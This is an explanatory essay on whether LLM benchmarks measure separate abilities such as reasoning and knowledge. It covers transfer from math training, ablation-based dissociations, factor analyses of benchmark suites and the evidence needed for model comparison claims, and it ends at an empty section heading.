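In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the model Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions, and the training reinforced those that reached the right answer. The table gives average scores on four benchmarks of each type.

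| Type of benchmark | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| "Non-reasoning" (conversation, instructions and similar) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind that average give 51.0.)

Supervised fine-tuning produced a strong single dissociation, raising mathematics scores while non-reasoning scores fell by more than half. Part of that fall may be due to the format of the model's answers. The score on HaluEval, in which a model judges whether an answer contains invented information, dropped from 35.7% to 2.3%. Guessing yes or no would score far higher, so the trained model was probably not answering in the expected form. Its score for following instructions also fell, from 69.2%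 to 42.3%.

Reinforcement learning raised the average scores for all three types, so it did not improve one without the others. This result is consistent with mathematical training strengthening a general ability, but also with it teaching the model to write out its work and finish with a clear answer, which helps on many tests. The score on ACPBench, a planning benchmark, rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, which accounts for about two-thirds of the gain in "other reasoning".

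Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 published reasoning models using a transferability index, which divides the average relative gain on other benchmarks by the average relative gain in mathematics. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently scored higher than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. But the index can mislead when a starting score is low. A second supervised version of Qwen got worse on two of the four benchmarks for other reasoning, yet its index for that category is 742% because its ACPBench score rose more than sixfold.

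The results also depend on the model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, used the same mathematics data to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma 3 12B. Reinforcement learning improved mathematics in both, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemma did worse on everything outside mathematics, while Qwen improved on some tests of knowledge and planning and declined broadly elsewhere. Mathematics could therefore improve while another score fell, but no training in this experiment improved the other tasks at the expense of mathematics, so this is again a single dissociation.

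Cheng and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mostly changes which strategies a model chooses. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after the training, and the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three strategies, while the trained model used binary search every time. Mathematical training raises the score on another task if that task needs a strategy the training favours, and lowers it if the task needs a strategy the training has made rarer. A gain on another task may therefore mean only that both tasks reward the same strategy, not that they require the same ability.

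Transfer can also go mainly in one direction. *When Domains Interact* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with data from mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Training on any of the four raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of competition problems, by about 20 percentage points, but logic and puzzle scores improved mainly after training on logic or puzzles. This is a single dissociation, because mathematics could improve without logic, but training on logic also improved mathematics. The similar gains from such different material suggest that much of the improvement in mathematics came from something other than learning mathematics.

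None of these experiments cleanly separates reasoning from knowledge, and one result suggests that training in reasoning can help with recall. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025) examined the facts in models' reasoning on science questions. Facts from the reasoning of mathematics-trained models were more useful for answering the questions than facts from the original models' reasoning. The original models already seemed to contain these facts, so the training probably made the models better at recalling them.

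By contrast, *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) reports that exploring wrong answers and then backtracking helps models with reasoning problems but can harm their knowledge. During training on factual questions, models sometimes invented false facts before reaching a correct answer, and the training reinforced both. Recall of the reinforced falsehoods rose by 4.83% on average, compared with 0.17% for falsehoods that were not part of the training.

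### Removing parts of a model

Disabling part of a model is closer to the original brain studies. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that store memorized text. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text. Changing the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) in some directions raises the loss on nearly all text, while changes in other directions affect it on only a few passages. Averaged over a lot of text, the loss curves sharply in the directions that affect nearly all text and is almost flat in the others.

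The researchers removed the flattest directions from three late layers of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. The share of memorized passages the model could recite exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, while the effect on benchmark scores varied.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 78.0% | 64.8% |
| TriviaQA with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% |
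| Counting listed objects | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| Working out the order of three objects | 56.4% | 60.8% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| OpenbookQA | 80.4% | 80.0% |

This is a single dissociation, in which factual recall and arithmetic got worse but logic did not. Difficulty doesn't explain it well, because the counting and ordering tests started with similar scores and only counting fell. The small gains in logic could be due to chance. Merullo and colleagues did not find a change that harmed logic but spared recall and arithmetic. Removing the widely used directions is unlikely to produce one, since it would probably damage every ability.

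The edit's effects also didn't match the usual benchmark labels. Desai and colleagues label GSM8K "reasoning" and OpenbookQA "knowledge", yet the edit harmed GSM8K badly and left OpenbookQA almost untouched. In one GSM8K problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep, and the question asks for the total. The edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added the numbers up to 220 instead of 260. It could still plan a solution, but GSM8K answers are scored only on the final number. The edit also affected some kinds of factual recall much more than others. Accuracy on common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to the original model.

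Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, started from abilities instead. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each of ten abilities, among them deduction and recall of stored facts. For each ability, they found the roughly 1% of weights in certain layers of Llama 3.1 8B that mattered most for its questions, set those weights to zero and ran ten ordinary benchmarks. Their ability impact score is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that it loses:

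impact = (score before − score after) / (score before − score from guessing).

| Weights disabled | NQ-Open (factual questions) | Logical deduction | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored knowledge | 0.086 | 0.047 | 0.091 |
| Deduction | 0.059 | 0.068 | 0.075 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.070 | 0.069 | 0.060 |

Disabling the knowledge weights hurt performance more on factual questions, and disabling the deduction weights hurt it more on logical deduction. This is a weak double dissociation, because each change lowered scores on both benchmarks and the differences are only 0.02 to 0.03. GSM8K scores even fell more when the knowledge weights were disabled than when the quantitative ones were. Across all ten abilities and ten benchmarks, scores fell in 95 of the 100 combinations. The benchmarks may share many requirements, or zeroing any 1% of the weights in these layers may harm a model. A comparison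 with randomly chosen weights would help distinguish these explanations.

Some of the published figures also conflict. Disabling the weights for recalling details from a passage lowered accuracy on NQ-Open from 17.9% to 12.0%. The formula gives an impact of 0.33 for that change, but the paper's main results list 0.09.

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer double dissociation between the two abilities. In Qwen2.5 7B, disabling the parts that were more active in recall tasks than in reasoning tasks lowered recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the parts that were more active in reasoning tasks lowered recall by 3% and reasoning by 14%. Disabling random parts of the same size lowered each by 2%.

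These are the right comparisons, but the test had only 30 questions of each kind, so a 15% fall is four or five questions. Some of the reasoning questions were very easy. In one, the model was told that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then had to name the continent Paris is in. The experiment needs repeating with many more questions and other models.

### Separate kinds of reasoning

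*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest double dissociations. It studied six models with 24 billion to 123 billion parameters, using 46 short tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Every problem came in two nearly identical versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16.

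They estimated how much each neuron (a single unit inside the model) matters for a task by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two versions by how strongly the model's answer depended on that activity. They then took the most important 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their activity with that from the alternative version, and measured accuracy on each of the other 45 tasks.

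| Domain of the disabled neurons | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Disabling a domain's neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 25.9 points in that domain and 2.5 points in the others. The damage was selective in every domain, so the results contain several double dissociations. Two other ways of disabling the neurons gave similar results. GPT-2, an early model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, did not show the separation between the three kinds of reasoning. This is evidence that the separation doesn't come merely from shared vocabulary within each domain.

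This is good evidence that "reasoning" covers several separable abilities. It doesn't show that reasoning and knowledge are separable, because none of the four domains was factual recall. Formal reasoning may also divide further. Han and colleagues grouped arithmetic with logic, but Merullo and colleagues' edit harmed only one of them. Both results can be right, because Han and colleagues found that tasks in the same domain share more neurons than tasks in different domains, so arithmetic could still have some neurons of its own.

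Other damage has been much less selective. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes 54 lesions, or disabled parts, that make models write like people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain injury. The median lesion reduced the probability of the correct answer on MMLU to about 40% of its original value. In Llama 2 models, accuracy on world history fell from around 70% to between 20% and 27%, about the level of guessing. The models may still have had the facts but been unable to use them to answer written questions, because they couldn't process language properly. Damaging one ability can therefore impair another that depends on it, even if the two are separate.

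Observing a model's activity gives weaker evidence than disabling parts of the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, found systematic differences in how models process benchmarks that mostly need recall and those that mostly need reasoning. They make no causal claims, and they treat recall and reasoning as ends of a continuum because most tasks need both. Different activity on two tasks is neither a single nor a double dissociation, because it doesn't show that a model could still do either task after losing what the other uses.

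### Models with uneven profiles

Differences between existing models can serve as natural experiments. Kim and colleagues report one such case for two models of similar size. Qwen2.5 7B scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge (82.7% versus 77.1%), but lower on the factual questions of NQ-Open (4.7% versus 17.9%). This has the form of a double dissociation, even though people often class both benchmarks as tests of knowledge. But NQ-Open requires a written answer that matches a reference exactly, so Qwen may have lost some credit for its wording.

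Small models trained for reasoning are likely to be strong in mathematics and weak in factual recall. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, 2025) separated what models could answer by retrieval from what they gained by reasoning further. Larger models were better at both, but their advantage was greater for knowledge. Further reasoning improved answers in mathematics, physics and chemistry but sometimes made them worse in subjects that depend mostly on knowledge. Developers can therefore train a small model to reason better more easily than they can increase the number of facts it can store.

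The Qwen model that Huan and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning changed in this direction. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 13.0% to 55.7%, while its score on HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose only from 37.6% to 40.2%. This is a single dissociation, and HeadQA is an imperfect measure of recall because some of its questions also need reasoning. For a double dissociation, the small model would have to beat another model on several mathematics tests and lose to it on several tests of recall. A larger, older model without special training in reasoning would be a natural comparison.

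Even a test of only factual questions can show that a model is stronger in one ability than another. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) measures how many questions a model answers correctly and how often it gives a wrong answer when it should have declined to answer. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but their rates of such wrong answers were 64% and 81% respectively. GPT-5 at its minimal setting had higher accuracy than Claude 4.5 Haiku but was less reliable.

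This crossing is a double dissociation between accuracy and reliability, but it may not reflect two abilities. A developer can make a model more or less willing to guess, and a model that guesses more will get a few more answers right. Developers' choices probably explain many uneven profiles, including the pattern of strengths that distinguishes Claude models in Epoch AI's data.

### How a general ability can coexist with separate parts

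All these dissociations are compatible with a general ability. In humans, injuries can harm one ability and spare another, yet people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Kim and colleagues chose their ten abilities using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence, which treats abilities as separate but correlated.

A dissociation is evidence about the parts of one model, whereas a correlation describes differences between models. Suppose that recall and logic scores correlate at 0.9 across 50 models, and that disabling the parts of each model used for recall lowers its recall score by exactly 15 points and leaves its logic score unchanged. The abilities are clearly separable, but the correlation is still 0.9, because subtracting the same amount from every model's recall score doesn't change the models' order or spacing.

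Dissociations count against the strictest version of the view, in which a single mechanism accounts for performance on every test. They are compatible with a milder version, in which a general capacity to learn from data determines how well each ability develops during training. They are also compatible with mutualism, since abilities that help each other grow during training could still be separable afterwards.

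Experiments could also look for a general mechanism that might work alongside the specialized ones. Disabling it should lower scores more on benchmarks with higher loadings on the general factor, after adjusting for difficulty. There is no reason to expect this pattern from disabling random weights.

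## How a benchmark suite could measure abilities separately

A benchmark suite meant only to produce one overall ranking can drop most of its questions and lose little, because the benchmarks agree with each other. Profiling each model's separate abilities requires a more carefully planned set of tests than any of the suites discussed so far.

### Shortening a suite for one overall ranking

Qian and colleagues cut their 15 benchmarks to about 35% of the original items. They kept items that distinguished between models and dropped items on which a smaller model often succeeded where a larger one from the same family failed. Rankings from the shortened benchmarks agreed with the full rankings at an average Kendall's τ of 0.93, meaning about 3.5% of model pairs changed order. Three further models, not used to select the items, moved by an average of one place in the overall ranking.

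Most of this saving doesn't depend on careful selection, since items picked at random gave a τ of 0.91 ± 0.04. The selected items gave steadier rankings, with an average τ of 0.69 between repeated draws, compared with 0.59 for random items. But the selection rule is a problem for measuring separate abilities, because it drops items that a small model gets right and a larger model from the same family gets wrong. Such an item may be faulty, or it may measure something that doesn't improve with size. Dropping these items will tend to make scores on every benchmark follow model size more closely, and so make the benchmarks agree more with each other.

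Very long benchmarks can be shortened more. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports that about 400 of HellaSwag's 10,000 items were enough to keep every model's shift in rank within 5%. About 50 items were enough to do this for 95% of the models.

A suite can also drop whole benchmarks. The Open LLM Leaderboard averaged six benchmarks, and *BenchScope* tried every set of four on its 4,576 models. The best set reproduced the full ranking with a τ of 0.943 and the worst with 0.764. The best set included both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, even though they rank models almost identically (ρ = 0.96). The full ranking counts twice whatever these two share, so a shorter suite has to do the same to match it. Three benchmarks picked for their independence reached a τ of only 0.837. The suite that best reproduces an overall ranking is therefore not the one that covers the widest range of abilities.

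Individual models can also change rank substantially even when τ is high. Dropping only MMLU-Pro gave a τ of 0.946, but the leading model fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places. Even with all six benchmarks included, a different model came first in 38% of trials when *BenchScope* weighted them randomly. A shortened suite is good enough for a rough comparison, but not for choosing between the best few models.

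### Defining each ability before testing it

The first step in building a profile of abilities is to define each ability and its limits. Desai and colleagues ask benchmark developers to document both, because without a definition nobody can tell whether a test is faulty or people just disagree about what the word means. A definition of reasoning, for example, would have to settle whether it includes common sense about everyday scenes. Researchers disagree about this, which is partly why HellaSwag has been given several labels.

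In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) makes the more ambitious proposal that researchers draw up a nomological network before they write any items. The term comes from Cronbach and Meehl and means a set of expected relations among constructs and between constructs and things people can observe. Their argument about the anxiety test used such a network, since it depended on what anxiety should and shouldn't correlate with.

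To measure an ability such as reasoning, a benchmark suite could start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model of human intelligence. The model has narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing a number sequence or judging a syllogism, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would write tests for the narrow tasks and score reasoning as a weighted combination of the results. Arithmetic word problems alone would then no longer count as a test of reasoning as a whole.

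The model also predicts that the broad capabilities will correlate, so a positive correlation between reasoning and knowledge would not count against either test. To be useful here, a network would have to predict roughly how high the correlation should be. Building detailed networks is hard in psychology because researchers can rarely give the same people tests of many constructs. Freiesleben points out that it is much easier to run a language model on more benchmarks.

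Categories from human psychology may not fit language models. Freiesleben acknowledges this risk but argues that a well-tested theory is a better starting point than none. People will also understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend, so starting from the human network keeps the technical meaning close to the ordinary one. The network for models may later prove different.

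Some evidence supports the objection. Ilić and Gignac took their four abilities from research on human intelligence, and their data did not support the grouping. But their tests were narrow, so the tests may have failed rather than the theory, an ambiguity Cronbach and Meehl warned about. Researchers could reduce it by writing down two rival networks in advance, one based on human intelligence research and the other on experiments with models, and checking which better predicts the correlations. The second could use, for example, the division into formal, physical and social reasoning that Han and colleagues found.

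### Crossing abilities with formats

The next step is to test every ability in at least two formats, using the same formats for all of them. Suppose a suite has a multiple-choice test and a free-response test for each of two abilities, reasoning and knowledge. A model's score on each test is the sum of five independent parts, with these variances:

- 0.60 for a general part that all four tests share
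- 0.15 for the ability, which the two tests of that ability share
- 0.05 for the format, which the two tests in that format share
- 0.10 for stable peculiarities of the single test
- 0.10 for measurement error.

Each test's total variance is 1, so the correlation between two tests is the sum of the variances of the parts they share. Two reasoning tests correlate at 0.60 + 0.15 = 0.75. If researchers keep only models of similar scale and the variance of the general part falls to 0.10, the total falls to 0.50, and the same two tests correlate at 0.25/0.50 = 0.50.

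| What the two tests share | All models | Models of similar scale | After removing the first principal component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Format | 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Neither | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| *Reliability of each test* | *0.90* | *0.80* | *0.70* |

In both samples, tests of the same ability agree better than tests in the same format, so the suite has discriminant validity. The gap is only 0.10 among all models but 0.20 among models of similar scale, so it is easier to detect in the second sample. However, that sample is smaller, and its scores are less reliable, as they are for any closely matched models.

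The last column is the same for both samples because removing the first principal component eliminates the general part entirely, whatever its size. The four tests have equal weights in that component, so removing it means subtracting each model's average over the four tests from each of its scores. This subtraction also forces the correlations to average −0.33, for the same reason that most of Krakauer's leftover correlations were negative. Tests of the same ability therefore still have something in common at 0.00, because all the values would be −0.33 if the suite had no separate abilities or format effects.

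The scores left after the subtraction are noisier. Among all models, the subtraction removes three-quarters of the total variance but only a quarter of the measurement error, so error rises from 10% of the variance to 30% and reliability falls from 0.90 to 0.70. Doubling the number of items in each test would halve the original error and raise the reliability of the remaining scores to 0.82.

Real data have the same problem. *BenchScope* took the scores of 153 models on BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark with 1,140 tasks, and repeatedly split the models into random halves. The average correlation between the halves was 0.86 for the first principal component, 0.69 for the second and below 0.5 for every later one. Interpreting a third or fourth component as an ability would therefore be risky, even with a benchmark this long.

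For a profile of one model, it is better to average over formats first. In the invented suite, subtracting a model's average knowledge score from its average reasoning score cancels out the general part and the format parts. Of the variance in the result, 60% comes from real differences in ability, 20% from peculiarities of the tests and 20% from error. More tests of each ability would reduce the last two.

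A real suite should include at least three abilities, because Campbell and Fiske's fourth requirement, that constructs relate to one another in the same way across formats, is not very informative with only two. It should also have about the same number of tests for each ability. With six reasoning tests and two knowledge tests, the first principal component would reflect reasoning more than knowledge, and removing it would remove much of the reasoning ability that researchers wanted to measure. Writing items in two formats takes a lot of work, since many multiple-choice questions are too vague without their options, as Chandak and colleagues found. Ratings like those in ADeLe could help researchers find items that depend mainly on one ability.

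Desai and colleagues needed only about 1,050 hours of computing on Nvidia's H200 chips to run 56 benchmarks on 53 models. They have published the models' individual answers, so developers of a new benchmark could run it on some of the same models and compare the results with the existing scores.

### Choosing comparable models

Selecting models by score instead of scale can create false evidence of separate abilities. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (Wang, 2026) measured the effective number of dimensions in 12 benchmarks, which can range from 1 (one component explains all the variance) to 12 (the benchmarks are uncorrelated). The number was 2.1 for 295 models and 4.8 for the half with the highest average scores. Selecting on the average lowers the correlations, because a model that is weak on one benchmark must be strong on others to reach the top half. The higher number therefore doesn't by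 itself show that abilities are more separate among strong models. Matching models on scale and release date is safer.

Even after adjusting for model size, the correlation between two benchmarks may depend on which models are included. *BenchScope* reports a size-adjusted correlation of 0.32 between MATH and MuSR across the 3,502 models with a known parameter count, but −0.63 in a selected group of 188 that included more well-known models. Someone who saw only the smaller group might conclude that mathematics and multi-step puzzles require opposing abilities. Researchers should therefore decide which models to include before they look at the scores.

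### Suites and scales that aim to separate abilities

Haznitrama and colleagues built three neuropsychological tests, together called NeuroCognition. In Raven's matrices, a model completes a grid of patterns. In the spatial working memory test, it opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid reopening any already shown to be empty. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, it matches cards by a rule that changes without warning. All three tests have text and image versions.

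As a check, the researchers compared each test with an existing benchmark that should require the same ability.

| Test | Comparison benchmark | Correlation | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices (images) | ARC-AGI 2, abstract puzzles | 0.87 | 6 |
| Spatial working memory (text, hard version) | Long HotPotQA, questions about long passages | 0.43 | 10 |
| Card sorting (text, hard version) | LLM Task Interference, switching between tasks | 0.24 | 10 |

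Only the first correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero, and it depends heavily on one model. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% on ARC-AGI 2, while the other five scored between 5% and 10%. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.65, but five models are too few to conclude anything.

By contrast, the correlation of only 0.09 between this image version and the standard benchmarks comes from all ten models. One of them, Qwen3-VL-235B, solved the most image matrices (49%, compared with 28% for GPT-5) but had no ARC-AGI 2 score. The high and low correlations therefore come from different groups of models.

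The text matrices came in two answer formats, and the models ranked differently in each, which a suite with only one format would not have shown. With answer options, Grok 4 Fast scored 69%, Claude Sonnet 4 56% and GPT-5 54%. When the models had to write the answer themselves, GPT-5 came first with 60.5%, ahead of Grok (55.5%) and Claude (38.5%). The researchers had turned off extended reasoning for Grok and Claude on this test, which may explain part of the change.

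The working memory test illustrates the objection to human categories. People scored 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their earlier moves and 0.98 when they could see them. The models could always see theirs, yet several scored close to zero on the harder image version. Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that people have trouble remembering the information, whereas models have trouble using information they already have. The test may therefore measure different abilities in people and in models.

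A 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates separate abilities from existing benchmark scores. It gives each model four ability values and each benchmark four weights, then predicts the model's score on a benchmark from the weighted sum of its abilities. It uses more than one ability partly because a single scale can't represent people and models together. Most people find the puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and score near chance on GPQA, while many models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI.

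The developers named the four abilities based on the benchmarks that depend on them most: fluid intelligence (ARC-AGI and similar puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning (benchmarks such as GPQA and FrontierMath), agentic capabilities (long tasks such as programming) and "legacy QA" (older question-answering benchmarks such as BoolQ). Knowledge and reasoning share one axis, which fits Desai and colleagues' finding. Legacy QA may reflect age more than ability, because the benchmarks that define it most clearly have no scores for models released after mid-2024.

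The four-ability index also shows how hard it is to recover abilities from scores that nobody collected for that purpose. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, and at first, repeated fits produced different sets of abilities. The developers had to assume that human experts are at least as good as less expert people at everything, and that new models in a family usually improve on older ones. With these assumptions, four abilities predicted scores left out of the fitting better than one ability did, but four of the ten fits still placed the human groups differently from the other six.

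A complete table of scores removes this difficulty, but a suite still needs several formats. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analyzed 5,055 models that had all answered the same 858 questions from six benchmarks. It found three factors, which it calls quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance. Questions from GSM8K had the highest loadings on the first, HellaSwag and WinoGrande on the second, and TruthfulQA on the third. The first and third factors therefore each rest mainly on a single benchmark, and could reflect that benchmark's style as easily as an ability. GSM8K is also the only one of the six that normally has no answer options. A multiple-choice version of its questions would help show whether the first factor reflects skill at mathematics or at writing out an answer.

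### Predicting performance outside the suite

A suite that passes all these checks might still measure abilities that matter only on its own tests. The remaining check is whether its scores predict performance on tasks outside the suite. If the scores measure the abilities they are named for, the reasoning score should predict performance on outside reasoning tasks better than the knowledge score does, and the knowledge score should be the better predictor for outside knowledge tasks.

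In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) ran a test of this kind on four commonsense benchmarks and a revised version of each: HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Social IQA (motives and reactions) and Physical IQA (everyday objects). They compared the rankings of 23 models on these benchmarks with their rankings on eight other tasks, such as reasoning about a character with a false belief.

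A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on an outside task by 5.7 to 6.3 places on average, depending on the benchmark. If the two rankings were unrelated, the expected difference for 23 models would be (23² − 1)/(3 × 23), or about 7.7 places, so the benchmarks predicted task rankings only modestly better than chance. Typically, about one of the top three models on a benchmark was also in the top three on a task. When the researchers scored the tasks by macro-F1, which gives each answer category equal weight, the average difference was larger, at 6.4 to 7.3 places.

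The correlations behind these averages varied widely between tasks. WinoGrande had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task, while several benchmarks had negative correlations with a task about implied meaning. Some of the outside tasks were also very short, with 31 items in one and 60 in another, so measurement error must account for part of the changes in ranking.

Overall, benchmarks correlated less with tasks from their own area, such as social reasoning, than with tasks from other areas. After Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, model family and three general benchmarks, none of the correlations remained statistically significant, although 23 models is a small sample for so many adjustments. The revised benchmarks, which filter or reword questions to avoid known flaws, were not reliably better than the originals at predicting the outside tasks.

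The commonsense scores were still useful for some tasks. The researchers predicted results for each family of models using only data from the other five families. Model size and general benchmarks alone explained 4% of the variance on a task about the plausibility of physical events, and adding commonsense scores raised this to 45%. On the false-belief task, the share rose from below zero (worse than predicting the average for every model) to 48%.

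The same comparison would work for a suite that claims to separate reasoning from knowledge. Researchers would predict models' scores on each outside task from the overall score, then add the profile and see whether the predictions improve for model families that weren't used to fit them. Each outside task would need enough items to give reliable scores. If the profile didn't improve predictions across a wide range of these tasks, one overall ranking would be as useful in practice, and a much shorter suite could provide it.

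## What a score can support in a claim about ability

Few benchmarks have passed checks like these, but people still use their scores to compare models' abilities. A comparison needs more evidence the further it goes beyond how the models performed on the test.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| X scores higher than Y on this test | The same questions and comparable settings for both models, and a difference too large to be chance |
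| X is more capable overall | A wide range of benchmarks, chosen before anyone saw the scores, and a result that doesn't depend on how one weights them |
| X reasons better than Y | Several tests of reasoning, in more than one format, that agree with one another better than with tests of other abilities |
| X reasons well but knows little | The same evidence for knowledge, a common standard for both abilities, and a reliable difference between them |

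### Higher scores and higher capability

Even the claim that one model would do better than another on similar questions can be hard to support. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's release page for its September 2026 model, lists GPQA Diamond scores of 96.0% for Astra and 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The benchmark has 198 questions, so the gap is between one and two questions. The standard error of each score is about 1.4 percentage points, so Astra might not do better on a new set of similar questions.

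Scores also depend on how a test is run. On the interactive puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 99.9% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, but OpenAI ran Astra with its own software, which changes two of the test's settings. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, compares cybersecurity scores on CyScenarioBench, but according to a footnote, each company's scores come from different tasks, so they can't support even the first claim. Astra's score on Terminal-Bench Science is 64.6% in OpenAI's table and 68.1% in Anthropic's.

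The result can also depend on the scoring rule. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of knowledge work, has both a rubric score and an Elo rating from head-to-head comparisons. In Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 nearly tied on the rubric (61.2% and 61.5%), but Opus was 131 Elo points ahead. By the usual formula, that lead means Opus would win about 68% of comparisons with Fable.

OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Astra leads Fable 5.1 on 14 of the 15 capability benchmarks for which OpenAI's tables include scores for both models. But the tables also include the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an outside company's composite of many benchmarks, on which Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 and Astra 61.2. Two other Claude models also scored higher than Astra on the index.

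The number of benchmarks a model wins in its developer's own table is weak evidence of overall capability, because the developer chooses which benchmarks to include. A composite from an outside organization, such as this index or the ECI, is better evidence, but it still depends on the choice of benchmarks and weights. A claim that one model is the most capable is therefore safer if several such composites agree.

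### Better reasoning

Astra and Fable 5.1 rank differently on reasoning depending on which company's headings one uses. Anthropic lists Humanity's Last Exam as "Multidisciplinary reasoning", and Fable 5.1 beats Astra on it by 65.6% to 57.2%. OpenAI lists the same test as "Academic" and the ARC-AGI puzzles as "Abstract reasoning". Astra beats Fable 5.1 on ARC-AGI-2 by 95.0% to 90.0%. The models could use tools on Humanity's Last Exam, so a high score on it may partly reflect skill with tools.

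More tests with the same label may not show whether a model is better at the ability the label names. In Epoch AI's data, two benchmarks rank a pair of models in the same order about 80% of the time if they share a category and about 75% of the time if they don't. In Desai and colleagues' data, sharing a label made no difference on average. A lead on a reasoning benchmark is some evidence that a model reasons better, but a lead on a knowledge benchmark may be nearly as good evidence. With current benchmarks, saying that one model reasons better than another adds little to saying that it is more capable overall.

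A narrower claim is easier to defend. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade school mathematics, but want more clarity when people extend its results to logical reasoning. They suggest rating how much reading and how much reasoning each problem demands, and accepting a mathematical expression as the answer and letting the scoring program evaluate it. The edited model that planned the sheep problem correctly but got a total of 220 instead of 260 would then have received credit for its reasoning.

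### Strong in one ability and weak in another

A model that scores 90% on GSM8K and 40% on a factual quiz doesn't necessarily reason better than it recalls facts, because the quiz may be harder. One solution is to compare the model with others. If it is one standard deviation above the average model on reasoning tests and one below on knowledge tests, it is relatively strong in reasoning.

The difference between two scores is less reliable than the scores themselves. Suppose that both tests have a variance of 1, reliabilities R₁ and R₂, and a correlation of r. The difference has a variance of 2 − 2r, of which R₁ + R₂ − 2r comes from true scores, so

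reliability of the difference = (R₁ + R₂ − 2r) / (2 − 2r).

If two benchmarks each have a reliability of 0.90 and their scores correlate at 0.73, the reliability of the difference between the scores is 0.34/0.54, or 0.63. If they correlate at 0.85, it falls to 0.33. With reliabilities fixed, the more closely two benchmarks agree, the larger the share of the variation in score differences that is noise. Even a reliable difference could come from the tests' formats rather than from distinct abilities.

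A claim about what kind of work a model suits can sound like a profile of its abilities, but it needs less evidence. For example, Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as "Our most capable model for technical work" and recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. Customers can check these claims by trying both models on tasks from their own work, without assuming that technical and everyday work require separate abilities.

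### The evidence that benchmark papers provide

Benchmark papers often provide only part of the evidence for such claims. In Bean and colleagues' review of 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they meant to measure, but about 41% had a widely accepted definition. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Even the first claim needs these when scores are close.

Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence of validity, including some that argued that their tasks were realistic or that their design better captured users' intentions. Only 35.2% compared their benchmark with others for similar phenomena, which can at best show convergent validity. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

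### A bias benchmark that resembles a reasoning test

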